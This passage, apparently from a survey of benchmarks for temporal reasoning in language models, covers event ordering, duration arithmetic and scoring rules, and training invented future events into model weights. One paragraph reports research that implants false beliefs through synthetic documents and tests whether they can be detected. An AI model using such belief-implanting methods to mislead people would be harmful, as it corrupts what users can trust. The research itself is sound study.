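| Scale-free (sparse, with a few hubs) | 53 | 74.7% | 79.1% |
| Barabási–Albert (denser, with hubs) | 144 | 61.9% | 71.0% |
| Erdős–Rényi (links placed at random) | 316 | 51.2% | 61.9% |
| Stochastic block (clusters) | 368 | 52.2% | 60.3% |
| Complete (every entity linked to every other) | 620 | 42.1% | 51.1% |

Accuracy falls almost in step with the number of facts in a graph, so higher scores on the realistic graphs from Wikidata don't show that models handle realistic networks better than artificial ones. The complete graphs contain about 24 times as many facts as the Wikidata graphs. Fatemi and colleagues argue that shape matters too, because models scored as well or better on some graphs with more facts. One of their examples is weak, since accuracy on the clustered graphs was only a point higher than on the random ones,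 and in the larger run it was lower. The scale-free graphs are better evidence. They contain more facts than the star graphs, yet accuracy on the two was equal in the first run and five points higher on the scale-free graphs in the second. One possible reason is that every fact in a star graph involves the same central entity, so more of the facts look relevant. Separating the effect of shape from that of the number of facts would require graphs of different shapes with the same number of facts.

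The larger run also shows that sorting is not always the hardest task. Gemini sorted only 14.8% of lists correctly on the complete graphs, but 88.7% on the small Wikidata graphs. On the latter, it did worst on questions about what came immediately before or after, answering 74.0% correctly.

### Sorting events the model already knows

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested sorting without any dates in the prompt. They asked GPT-4.1 for the years of a large set of twentieth-century events and kept only the events it dated correctly. They then gave the model shuffled lists of these events to put in order, with 20 trials for each list length. They report Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The table converts this to the share of pairs in the right order.

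| Events in the list | Pairs | Pairs in the right order | Lists exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 94% | 45% |
| 10 | 45 | 94% | 10% |
| 20 | 190 | 94% | 0% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 91% | 0% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 83% | 0% |

The share of perfect lists in the last column falls between 5 and 20 events, but the share of correct pairs hardly changes over that range. Most of the early fall in perfect lists comes from having more pairs to get right. If each pair independently had a 94% chance of being right, a list of 5 would be perfect about 54% of the time and a list of 10 about 6% of the time. Pairs in a list are not really independent, but these figures are close to the observed 45% and 10%. The model's accuracy on individual pairs clearly declines only in the longest lists.

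When asked to put lists of US presidents in order, GPT-4.1 left out at least one president in 42 of 200 trials and added one who was not on the list in 64. The longest list had 43 names, and the researchers had excluded only Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump, because their terms were not consecutive. These two were therefore the only presidents left to add, and the model added at least one name in 95% of the trials with that list. It seems to have recited the familiar sequence from memory instead of sorting the names in the prompt.

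Giving a model time to reason removed these errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted every list of presidents perfectly with extended thinking on, as did GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort. Without extended thinking, Claude did about as well as GPT-4.1, and GPT-5 at minimal effort was similar. But the models had memorized the order of the presidents. In one reasoning trace, Claude recalled the presidents' terms in order and marked those who were not on the list. This method doesn't work for invented events, because the model has no memorized sequence to start from.

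Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman also asked GPT-4.1 to select the presidents who met some condition and then sort them. It failed mainly at selecting them. In 100 attempts, it never selected exactly the presidents born in Ohio or Virginia. Some of these errors may have come from gaps in its knowledge, since the researchers had checked only whether it knew when each president took office. But such gaps don't explain why it correctly selected the presidents whose first names begin with A, B or C only twice in 100 attempts. It often went by surname instead, adding Biden and Bush. GPT-5 made no errors on the combined task at medium or high effort. As in *Test of Time*, a model may score poorly on sorting because it is bad at selecting what to sort.

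### Working out the order from a story

In all these tests, the prompt gives dates or the model recalls them. Stories often give no dates and instead say that something happened while someone was away, or had already happened by July. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 360 short English narratives of this kind, most set in Bangladesh. Only 22 mention a year or a day of the month. For each narrative, a model received a list of 8 to 78 events and had to fill in a grid with one of Allen's 13 relations for every pair, in both directions.

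The table shows four of the five models tested in October 2026. The fifth, Mistral-Nemo, produced almost no usable answers. Macro-F1, reported here out of 100, gives each of the 13 relations equal weight.

| Model | Accuracy, all pairs | Macro-F1 | Pairs answered | Accuracy on answered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45.2% | 27.0 | 60.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 35.0% | 21.5 | 48.1% | 72.8% |
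| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 32.8% | 12.8 | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 20.2% | 11.9 | 34.5% | 58.5% |
| Always answering "before" | 60.7% | 5.8 | 100% | 60.7% |

No model matched the 61% accuracy of always answering "before". But many of the models' errors were clerical. If a row of the grid had one symbol too many or too few, the scoring program could not match answers to pairs and discarded the whole row. The researchers later wrote a more lenient program, which recovered enough answers to raise DeepSeek to the same accuracy as always answering "before". Asking about one pair at a time would avoid this problem but would require many more questions.

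Among the answers that did count, the models almost never recognised overlaps, scoring at most 7 out of 100 on them, though overlaps made up only 2.5% of pairs. The models also had trouble with flashbacks. On pairs where one event came before the other, DeepSeek was correct about 91% to 92% of the time when the story, the event list or both gave the events in chronological order. Its accuracy fell to 74% when both put the later event first.

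These errors mostly came from misreading the story, not from failing to combine relations, such as inferring that a job offer came after the application because the interview came after the application and the offer came after the interview. Sakhawat and colleagues found that cases where a model had the premises right but the conclusion wrong made up only 4.4% of DeepSeek's errors on events at least two sentences apart, and a smaller share of the other models' errors. This fits GPT-5.2's near-perfect score on the abstract rules, though the comparison is loose because GPT-5.2 was not tested on the stories. The models that were tested on them were inexpensive, and the whole experiment cost about nine dollars, so stronger models might do considerably better.

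Checking for logical consistency can't replace an answer key, because a model's answers can be consistent and still wrong. If a model says that the interview was before the offer, it should also say that the offer was after the interview. Qwen broke this rule in 37.6% of the pairs it answered in both directions, and DeepSeek in only 0.3%. But DeepSeek was wrong on a quarter of the pairs it answered. A model that puts an event in the wrong month can relate it to every other event without contradicting itself.

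Making the answers consistent did not help much either. Sakhawat and colleagues used a program to find the consistent timeline closest to each model's answers. This changed DeepSeek's accuracy on the pairs it had answered by less than 0.1 points. The program also filled in the missing answers, which raised accuracy over all pairs to 59.1%. Writing "before" in every gap raised it to 70.2%.

The answer key was inconsistent in 32 of the 360 stories, where the annotators had recorded that A meets B, B meets C and A meets C. This is impossible because B takes up time between A and C. Leaving those stories out did not change the ranking of the models. The researchers have not yet measured how often annotators agree, so nobody knows what score a careful human reader would get. A synthetic timeline can avoid such contradictions if a program computes the relations from each event's start and end before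 anyone writes the story.

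## Measuring how long things lasted

To work out how long something lasted, a model has to find the events that started and ended it, date each one, decide which days to count, and subtract. A mistake at any step makes the answer wrong, and the answer alone often doesn't show which step failed.

Reyl's suspension from the port is an easy case because the record gives both dates, 10 June and 1 September 2031. The difference is 83 days, made up of the 20 days left in June after the 10th, 31 in July, 31 in August and 1 in September. Someone who counts both the first day and the last gets 84. If each change takes effect at the start of its day, 83 is right, because Reyl was back at work on 1 September. But people often count both ends, as when they say a festival from Friday to Sunday lasts three days. A tester who wants a single right answer should state the rule in the question.

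### Counting conventions

Some testers accept more than one answer instead, which is harder to do consistently than it looks. One question in *TIME* (2026) concerns the time between two messages, sent at 8:22 on 12 November 2022 and 8:07 on 1 March 2024. The marking rule accepts 475 days or 474, "depending on whether the start day is counted". Subtracting the dates gives 475, and 474 is the number of complete 24-hour days, since the last day was 15 minutes short. Counting both the first and last dates gives 476, which the rule rejects. Yet the rule also accepts "1 year, 3 months, 19 days", which counts both dates, since subtraction gives 18 days rather than 19. A model that counts both dates therefore passes only if it answers in years, months and days rather than in total days.

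*MemCode* (2026) uses a language model to mark answers and instructs it to allow either way of counting, as well as differences of one unit. This accepts answers based on a reasonable reading of the question, but it also accepts answers that are wrong because they miss a leap day. For answers in months, the allowed difference is about 30 days.

Years and months cause further trouble because their lengths vary. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025), a period of 10 years and 21 days starting on 26 February 1068 lasts 3,674 days. The same period starting on 1 March would last 3,673 days because it would include two leap days instead of three.

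Answers in months can also depend on the direction of counting. From 15 January to 10 March 2025 is 54 days. Counting forward, one month ends on 15 February, which gives an answer of one month and 23 days. Counting back from 10 March, one month ends on 10 February, which gives one month and 26 days. Both answers are defensible, so asking for days is safer.

### An app tested for six months

In many questions, the text doesn't state one of the dates. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) reproduces a NeoQA question about Viroscope, an invented app for tracking epidemics. It asks how much time passed between the inferred start of the app's testing phase and a company's report about its future. One article says the app came out on 15 November 2024 after six months of testing, and another dates the report to 12 August 2025.

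Testing began on 15 May 2024, six months before the launch. One year later is 15 May 2025, two more months is 15 July, and 28 more days is 12 August, so the answer is 1 year, 2 months and 28 days. That is 365 + 61 + 28 = 454 days, with no leap day because 29 February 2024 came before testing began.

With an invented timeline, a tester can work out in advance what each likely mistake would produce.

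| Mistake | Resulting answer |
|---|---|
| Starting from the launch | 270 days |
| Counting six months forward from the launch | 89 days |
| Treating six months as 180 days | 450 days |
| Counting both the first and last day | 455 days |

The first two mistakes come from misunderstanding the article, and the other two from the calendar or the counting rule. A marker who records only that an answer is wrong loses the cause of the mistake.

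The stored answer is more exact than the evidence supports, because it assumes that testing ended on launch day and lasted exactly six months. The article establishes neither. The word "inferred" in the question and the list of answer options make the intended reading fairly clear. If a model had to write its own answer, "about 15 months" would arguably be more careful.

### Subtraction without the story

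The arithmetic part of *Test of Time* puts the dates in the question, so models don't have to search for evidence. Fatemi and colleagues collected a small set of questions from earlier benchmarks and the web, which fifteen annotators then expanded. The researchers removed corner cases and questions that required extensive knowledge, then turned each remaining question into a short program that inserts random values and computes the answer. This produced 1,850 questions, 200 of them on durations. The table shows the results for the five models tested in summer 2024.

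| Kind of question | Average of five models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Time zones | 86.2% | 92.0% |
| Adding a period to a date or subtracting it | 68.7% | 76.3% |
| Comparing dates in different formats | 57.3% | 66.6% |
| Several operations combined | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| Questions with a twist | 45.0% | 53.2% |
| Finding free slots in schedules | 42.2% | 53.2% |
| Time between two dates or times | 15.4% | 15.0% |

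The five models averaged 74% on questions in the semantic part about how long a relation lasted, even though they first had to find the right fact among many. Those questions stated the rule and required only subtracting one whole year from another. The gap suggests that the models had trouble with the calendar rather than with subtraction.

One of the duration questions asks for Stella's age in days when William was 400 days old. Stella was born on 16 December 1999 and William on 3 October 2000. Their births were 292 days apart, including 29 February 2000, so she was 692 days old. A model that overlooks the leap day would answer 691.

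The 15% average may still exaggerate the difficulty. Counting the days between two dates is similar to adding days to a date, which the models did correctly 69% of the time. All five models also scored between 13.5% and 17.5% on durations, although they differed by as much as 36 points on other kinds of question. Scores this similar suggest that some feature of the questions, such as an unstated counting rule or the required answer format, contributed to the failures.

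The most common error was being off by exactly one day. On duration questions, about 21% of GPT-4's wrong answers and 25% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's were within a day of the correct answer. Counting these as correct would have roughly doubled both models' scores, but only to about 34% and 35%.

Fatemi and colleagues describe two other frequent mistakes. Models mishandled leap years when a period covered several years, and they counted in the wrong direction. For example, 11 February to 11 October 2002 is eight months, but models sometimes answered four, the time from October to the following February. Counting in the wrong direction was especially common in questions that involve going back in time, such as finding someone's age in days from their date of birth and today's date.

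Such questions depend on knowing the calendar as much as on mathematics. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood and colleagues had GPT-4o rate, from 0 to 5, how much each question in several benchmarks requires various abilities. Only 41 questions in the arithmetic part of *Test of Time* scored 3 or more for quantitative reasoning, compared with 679 in the semantic part. Across the benchmarks, performance depended more on how much knowledge a question required than on how much quantitative or logical reasoning it required. These ratings are a model's judgements, but they fit the kinds of mistake Fatemi and colleagues found.

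In *STaD*, An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) broke about 1,450 of the arithmetic questions into steps. They tested six small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, which answered 18% to 46% of the full questions correctly. On separate steps, the models got 42% to 71% right when adding or subtracting lengths of time, but only 16% to 23% when the step required using the calendar. The step scores may be too low, because a step can be unclear out of context. For example, the models scored 2% to 14% on putting events in order, which is implausibly low for an easy task.

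An and colleagues then supplied the answers to the first few steps and recorded how much help each model needed to finish correctly. Interpreting dates and times written in ordinary language was among the most frequent obstacles, both alone and combined with calendar arithmetic. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy varies greatly between languages. It links failures in languages with little training data to how models split a written date into fragments before processing it.

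### How wrong is one day?

*Test of Time* compares each answer with a stored one and accepts only an exact match. An answer of 84 days for Reyl's suspension would therefore count the same as 8,400. Abbood, Meng and Collier (2025), in *Time to Revisit Exact Match*, propose measuring the size of the error as well. For a right answer *y* and a model's answer *m*, one of their measures is

error = 100% × |*m* − *y*| / (|*m*| + |*y*|)

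averaged over all questions, with 100% for an answer that a program cannot read. Answering 84 instead of 83 gives an error of 0.6%. Answering 270 days to the Viroscope question, by starting from the launch, gives 25%.

They applied this measure to 3,434 questions whose answers are dates or lengths of time, about half of them from *Test of Time*. The formula works only for lengths and years, so they used a different measure for full dates. Llama 3.3 70B had the most exact matches of six downloadable models, but Qwen2.5 14B had the smallest average error. When asked how many days the Ingenuity helicopter took to reach Mars, for instance, Llama made an arithmetic mistake and answered 0.057, although the journey took months. The most common error was again being off by one unit. Some of these answers were not really wrong, since someone born in 1980, for example, could be 19 or 20 in 2000.

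When errors are scored as percentages, a one-day mistake counts for less as the period gets longer, but one day can decide whether an appeal is in time or a traveller has overstayed a visa. With a synthetic timeline, a tester can state the counting rule, require an exact answer, and report the size of the errors separately, so that readers can see whether a model is often off by a day or occasionally off by a year.

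### Finding the dates or combining them

When a model gets a duration question about a set of articles wrong, it may have overlooked a date or mishandled the two dates it found. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes with 402 NeoQA questions that each need exactly two articles. They placed the two among 16 others and moved them between the beginning, middle and end of the prompt. In some runs, they also added an instruction that named either the two articles containing the answer or two wrong ones.

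The same experiment on 1,246 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark based on Wikipedia articles, showed that position affected accuracy. Moving both needed articles from the beginning to the end lowered the accuracy of Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, by almost 15 points. The distance between the two articles made little difference. When one was in a favourable position and the other was not, accuracy fell nearly to the level for the worse position. Pointing out the right articles raised scores by 2 to 12 points, depending on the model and position.

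On NeoQA, by contrast, position had little effect, and pointing out the right articles added only 0.5 to 6.4 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the questions. To find the county where the racing driver Lloyd Dane was born, a model must first learn that he was born in Eldon, Missouri, and then look up Eldon. If it misses the first article, it doesn't know what to look for in the second. A duration question usually names both events, so the model can look for the two dates in any order. If it misses one, it can still find the other and then search again for the missing date.

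This is a good reason to expect duration questions to be less fragile, but the experiment does not show that they are. NeoQA also contains chained questions, such as the one about Selvia Renek, and Zhang and colleagues do not report separate scores for durations. They acknowledge that NeoQA's answer options, which MuSiQue lacks, may also have helped models locate the relevant text.

Detailed results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, help show where NeoQA answers go wrong. The figures for 18 articles are averages over the three positions.

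| Articles in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 18 from the same story | 51.9% |
| The same 18, with the two needed ones pointed out | 53.9% |
| The same 18, with two wrong ones pointed out | 53.4% |
| The two needed ones and 16 from other stories | 59.8% |
| Only the two needed ones | 68.9% |

Removing the other 16 articles raised the model's accuracy by 17 points, so part of the difficulty is finding the evidence. But the model still failed on 31% of the questions without those articles. The five main models scored between 63% and 72% in this condition. Their remaining errors must come from combining the facts, from arithmetic, or from deflecting when the evidence was sufficient.

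Pointing this model to the wrong articles helped it almost as much as pointing it to the right ones. This may be because both instructions indicated that the answer was in the articles, making the model less likely to choose "unanswerable". If so, even the small gain from pointing out the right articles came partly from answering more often rather than from better search.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, which raised its average output from 250 tokens per question to roughly 1,500. With only the two needed NeoQA articles, it scored 71.6% whether the mode was on or off. With all 18 articles, it scored at least that high with the mode on, so the irrelevant articles no longer lowered its score. The extra reasoning seems to have helped it find the evidence but not combine it. All these models are small, so the result may not apply to the strongest ones.

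A tester could separate the steps further by asking the Viroscope question with all the articles, then with only the two needed ones, and then with just the dates 15 May 2024 and 12 August 2025. The difference between the first two scores would show how much the score drops when the model has to find the evidence, and the difference between the second and third would show how much it drops when the model has to infer the start date. Any errors in the third version would come from the calendar or the counting rule. Asking the model to state its start and end dates along with the total would provide much of the same information with a single question.

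### Calculators and code

Wang and Dong (2026), in *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, made this kind of comparison with real facts. Each of their 600 puzzles lists several conditions, and the model must name every date that meets all of them. A simple puzzle might ask for the second Friday of June in a leap year when Barack Obama was president. The answers are 8 June 2012 and 10 June 2016, and giving only one counts as wrong. A second version of each puzzle replaces any condition that needs outside knowledge with the dates themselves, such as the start and end of Obama's presidency. The table shows the share of puzzles that four OpenAI models from 2025 solved without tools.

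| Model | Facts to recall | Dates spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 15.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 9.3% | 41.8% |

GPT-5 was the best of the 13 models tested. Spelling out the dates eliminated about two thirds of its failures, but only about two fifths of GPT-4.1's. GPT-5's main difficulty was therefore establishing the dates, whereas GPT-4.1 more often failed to combine the conditions correctly even when given the dates. For comparison, one of the researchers, using a web browser, solved about 80% of a sample of 30 puzzles.

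Web search improved the results, but nearly always by less than spelling out the dates. Letting the models run code lowered GPT-5's score on puzzles with facts to recall, with or without search results. It helped GPT-4.1 when combined with search, but the score was still lower than with the dates spelled out. Code can check every date in a decade against a list of conditions, but it will return the wrong dates if the model enters the wrong years for a presidency.

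These puzzles involve finding dates rather than measuring durations. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring durations, with a benchmark that includes a date calculator. One question is how many days there are between 25 February and 10 March 2024, which is 14 because of the leap day. Llama 3.3 70B's overall accuracy was 53% without tools on all 18 kinds of task, and 83% with tools on the 15 kinds that need only one step. But the paper gives no separate figures for dates, and no published test appears to show how 2026 models perform on duration questions with and without a calculator.

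A model with a calculator can still get a duration wrong if it enters the wrong date. The calculator in this benchmark has one function that returns the number of days between two dates and another that adds a number of days to a date. To go back six months from the launch of Viroscope, a model would have to work out for itself that this means 184 days. If it entered the launch date as the start of testing, the calculator would correctly return 270 days, but the answer would be wrong by half a year.

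## Invented future events trained into a model

In every test with invented events so far, the model read about them in its prompt. A developer can also train a model on new facts, which changes its parameters, or weights, so that it can answer without any documents. Two dated articles in a prompt stay separate, but training a model on "Tarn runs the port" changes some of the weights that produced the earlier answer, "Reyl", and may weaken or erase that answer.

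*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* introduces ParallelEvents, a benchmark that tests this kind of update with 41 sets of linked facts about invented events dated 2030 to 2035. The events involve real countries and institutions, unlike those in NeoQA, where all the people and places are fictional.

### Typhoons, a World Cup and an election

The events include earthquakes, typhoons, the 2034 football World Cup, a UK general election, an economic crisis and the founding of new cities in China and the United States. The party leaders in the election are all invented, and the World Cup squads contain equal numbers of real and invented players.

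Three kinds of fact describe each event. An attribute gives a value, such as Typhoon Kael's wind speed of 130 knots. A relation connects two entities, such as the typhoon and Japan, where it struck. A causal link connects two events, such as the typhoon and the floods it caused in Okinawa in 2032. The World Cup alone has 47,748 facts, including the names of players' spouses, but usually only 20 to 50 facts affect an event's outcome. Most of the events are unrelated, so ParallelEvents is closer to a collection of short timelines than to a single long one.

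Zheng and colleagues created each event by giving a language model the Wikidata entry for a real one and asking for an invented one in the same format. They kept anything already known about scheduled events, such as a tournament's venue. Two people then checked the results for local and global consistency. An event is locally consistent if its own facts fit together, such as a typhoon's wind speed and its severity. Events are globally consistent if they fit with each other, so two typhoons can't strike the same place at the same time. The checkers discarded and replaced about 27% of the events, and corrected 35% of the entities in those they accepted. Common faults included duplicate coaches, events in an impossible order and invalid tournament brackets. The whole process took about 350 hours.

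A single-hop question asks for one fact, such as the typhoon's wind speed. A multi-hop question requires following a chain of about three facts on average. A causal question asks about a consequence not among the recorded facts, such as what happened to insurance premiums after a disaster. Its answer counts as correct if it identifies a relevant cause and the right trend.

### Why not move Britain to Oceania?

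Many earlier tests of this kind used counterfactual edits, which replace a true fact about the present with a false one, such as placing the United Kingdom in Oceania. This edit is safe from contamination, since no honest source would confirm it, but it contradicts much else that the model has learned. For example, it leaves unclear whether England is still a likely winner of the 2028 European Football Championship. A model's wrong answer might then show only that the edit made no sense. Real news avoids these contradictions, but later models learn it in training.

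Zheng and colleagues measured the conflict by counting Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of a fact and its original value. For example, the United Kingdom and Europe appear together in 120,340 articles. In MQuAKE-CF, a set of counterfactual edits, 38% of pairs appear together in at least 1,000 articles, compared with 0.4% in ParallelEvents. After edits to such well-documented facts, Llama 3.1 8B answered 17.9% of related questions correctly. The paper describes these edits as training in one place and as prompting in another, so the figure is weak evidence about edits trained into a model's weights.

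Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Believe It or Not*. They trained models on tens of thousands of model-written documents that treated a false statement as true. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Beliefs about invented events dated after the training cutoff were much more robust. The researchers could use a smaller model's internal activity to distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true facts, but not any of the invented events dated after the cutoff. This supports using plausible future events, at least for training.

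### How SYNAPSE trains the facts in

Zheng and colleagues' training method, SYNAPSE, has two stages. In the first, GPT-4.1 writes 6 to 15 news articles about each event, and the model being trained learns to predict their text, much as it did in its original training.

In the second stage, the model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The preferred answer includes reasoning that leads to the new fact, while the rejected answer may be an invention, an unnecessary deflection or the superseded value. In other pairs, about events and details the model has not learned, the preferred answer is a deflection. A general set of preference pairs helps preserve the model's other abilities.

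Both stages matter. With 150 facts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.5% after either stage alone and 85.6% after the full procedure.

### Results with 542 facts

The main experiment inserted 542 facts into three small open models and tested them with 1,314 questions. SYNAPSE scored 73.7% with Llama 3.1 8B, 64.9% with Olmo 3 7B and 79.1% with Gemma 3 4B. The best earlier approach, putting facts in the prompt, scored 63.3%, 57.7% and 53.7% on the same models, averaged over two versions. SYNAPSE's average gain across the three models was 14.3 points.

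The type of question made a large difference, as the detailed results for two of the models show.

| Model and method | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Causal | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 32 retrieved facts in the prompt | 95.5% | 44.0% | 41.4% | 64.2% |
| Llama, all 542 facts in the prompt | 92.9% | 53.5% | 29.3% | 62.4% |
| Llama, SYNAPSE | 87.5% | 44.2% | 84.3% | 73.7% |
| Olmo, 32 retrieved facts in the prompt | 94.0% | 28.0% | 43.7% | 59.6% |
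| Olmo, all 542 facts in the prompt | 87.9% | 41.4% | 26.2% | 55.9% |
| Olmo, SYNAPSE | 73.5% | 35.0% | 83.0% | 64.9% |

SYNAPSE's overall lead in these two models comes from the causal questions. Without them, Llama would score 69.3% with SYNAPSE and 73.8% with 32 facts in the prompt. Prompting was better for single facts, especially exact numbers, which made up 64% of the cases where it beat SYNAPSE. It was also better for multi-hop questions when the prompt contained every fact.

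The causal results are hard to compare directly because the two approaches did not face quite the same task. A model that has only the recorded facts may reasonably deflect when asked about a consequence they don't mention, and NeoQA would reward it for doing so. SYNAPSE trains a model on articles that discuss consequences and on pairs that penalise unnecessary deflection. Access to the articles doesn't fully explain the gain, since supplying the same synthetic material to the prompting method lowered Llama's score to 53.6%. A greater willingness to answer probably explains part of it. In Llama and Gemma, that willingness did not extend to 258 questions that the models should not have been able to answer. Llama deflected on these about as often as before and Gemma more often, but Olmo's deflection rate fell from 77% to 66%.

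Older training methods did poorly. Four model editors, which make small, targeted changes to the weights, scored between 1.5% and 9.2% with Llama. They change what a model already associates with a name, but most of the names here were new to Llama.

### Why did retrieval fail?

Some more elaborate retrieval methods, including MeLLo and PokeMQA, search for facts one step at a time and put them in the prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged only 17% accuracy and deflected on 73% of questions. According to Zheng and colleagues, this was because the methods often failed to find the relevant facts, and the model often deflected even when it had them.

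The second reason fits other findings about events after a model's training cutoff. Slocum and colleagues found that an untrained model refused about half of open-ended questions about such events, often because the events were too recent, while a trained one refused about 20%. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model on thousands of invented facts so that it would treat any new fact placed in a special part of its prompt as its own knowledge. This worked fairly well for many false statements about the past. For events after the cutoff, the model more often named the prompt as its source, which would be a fault in their experiment but is good behaviour in an assistant reading the news.

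The much simpler method in the table also retrieves facts, and it scored 64.2% with the same model, so the 17% figure does not represent retrieval in general. Retrieval also works well with SYNAPSE training, as giving the trained Llama ten retrieved facts raised its accuracy on single-hop questions from 87.5% to 98.5%.

### The old value and the new

ParallelEvents does not ask the same question for successive dates. When an event changes something about a real country or office, the instructions for writing questions ask for what is new, such as the name of the new prime minister. No question asks who held the post before the invented election, so a model could forget the earlier prime minister without losing marks. The main experiment did not include the election, since its 542 facts came from disasters and sport, which mostly add facts rather than replace them. A larger run with 1,536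 facts included the election.

SYNAPSE may also encourage this kind of forgetting, because it uses superseded values as rejected answers. Making the old value less probable for questions about the new event could also make it less probable for questions about the earlier period, when it was correct. In a separate test with 100 counterfactual edits, training only on the changed facts cut accuracy on unaffected questions from 54% to 10%. Adding examples in which the true answer was preferred brought it back to 52%. This suggests that including questions about the earlier period, with the old value as the preferred answer, could reduce forgetting when facts change, though nobody has yet tried this with ParallelEvents.

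An older benchmark, AToKe, tests both the old and the new value. In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) took 8,820 sequences of dated facts, such as successive heads of government, and edited GPT-J to give the next value in each sequence. They then asked the model who held the position in the new period and who held it in the old one. With the editing method ROME, the model gave the correct value for the new period nearly 100% of the time, but for the old period only 2.4% of the time. Editing in both values with their dates raised accuracy for the old period to 20% with ROME and to about 30% with two other methods.

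More recent training methods can score far higher. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) report 98.2% overall accuracy on AToKe, with the model choosing the old or new value according to the period in the question. They first trained the model on paraphrased facts, then on pairs in which a reference answer was preferred to the model's own. Many of the model's own answers were already correct and differed from the reference only in style. Ordinary DPO made these answers less probable too, and did not improve accuracy. In such pairs, they reversed the preference, with a weight that cancelled the effect of style. Their procedure differs from Yin and colleagues', so the scores are not directly comparable, but they show that a model can store both values.

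Zheng and colleagues inserted all their facts in a single batch, but updates that arrive one after another are harder. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, tested methods of updating a model on real changes from 2024 and 2025, and found that most had problems such as forgetting and inconsistency over time. They argue that model editors are designed to overwrite a model's existing knowledge, and that a repeatedly edited model has no principled way to distinguish past from current information. A model that always gave the latest value could still be right about an earlier date by accident. Elon Musk was the world's richest person on 20 August 2025, lost the position to Larry Ellison on 10 September and regained it the next day, so the latest value is correct for August but wrong for 10 September.

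Average accuracy can also hide errors that an update introduces. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) trained models on recent web pages and compared their answers to each question before and after. On true-or-false questions about news from after OLMo 2 7B's original cutoff, 25.3% of the model's answers changed from wrong to right and 13.1% from right to wrong, a net gain of 12.2 points. Guessing must account for some of the changes in both directions.

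A tester could do the same with the port by training a model on the reports up to 30 June 2031 and asking who ran the port on 1 May and on 1 July. The tester would then train the model on the later reports and ask again. If the model's answer for 1 July changed from "Tarn" to "Reyl", the second round of training would have overwritten a fact that was still true for that date.

### When the future arrives

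The dates in ParallelEvents will eventually pass. Moving a hurricane to a later date is easy if it stays in the right season, but a scheduled event is harder to move. The World Cup takes place every four years, so the 2034 tournament could move to 2038 but not to 2037. Even in 2038, it would have the wrong host, and the real players in its squads would be four years older.

If the dates stay as they are, the real tournament in 2034 will produce a real winner, which will make the invented result a counterfactual edit. The conflict will begin earlier, as news about qualification and squads enters training data. A model trained in 2027 would learn the invented result as new information, but one trained in 2035 would have to override the real result, so their scores would not be comparable. AToKe already has this problem, because Yin and colleagues extended real sequences that ended in 2022 with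 invented values dated as late as 2028.

The damage may be limited, because Slocum and colleagues also implanted false versions of recent events that the model already knew about, such as a golfer's decision in 2022, and most of these held up well under questioning. A false World Cup winner would probably be easier to train in than the claim that Britain is in Oceania. The invented disasters, such as Typhoon Kael, should last longer still, since few real articles will contradict them.

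Some of SYNAPSE's training pairs teach the model to decline questions about 2036 onwards on the grounds that its knowledge ends in December 2035. But it has learned about only a few dozen invented events from the early 2030s, and nothing about most of what happens between its real training cutoff and those events. A tester who relied on the stated cutoff would misjudge the real one by years.

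## Benchmarks built on real events and what models already remember

Training a model on invented events takes deliberate effort, but new models learn real news whenever developers train them on recent text. A benchmark built from last month's news therefore starts with questions that no model can answer from memory, but newer models learn the answers. Its makers can keep replacing the questions or find a use for those that models can already answer from memory.

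### Quizzes, dated questions and updated answers

*RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) used news quizzes that journalists had already written. Every Saturday at 3 a.m. GMT, the researchers posted about 30 multiple-choice questions from the weekly quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. Anyone could submit a system's answers until the next set appeared. Systems could search the web themselves or use articles that the researchers had found with Google.

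On the 1,470 questions from the first year, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 44.9% correctly from memory and 66.5% with current news articles in its prompt. With passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia instead, it answered 43.9% correctly, no better than with no documents. When the articles did not contain the answer, GPT-3 tended to give an outdated one. The researchers, using Google, correctly answered 96.7% of a sample of 300 questions. About 12% of the questions did not require recent news. For example, when Microsoft retired Internet Explorer, one question was about the year the browser first appeared.

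*StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022) draws its questions from about 11 million English news articles published from 2007 to 2020. Each question has two dates, the date on which someone might ask it and the publication date of an article that answers it. In the test set, all the asking dates are in 2020. About half the test questions concern articles from the month before the asking date, to check whether a model has learned the latest news. The rest draw on the whole period, to check whether it has forgotten older news.

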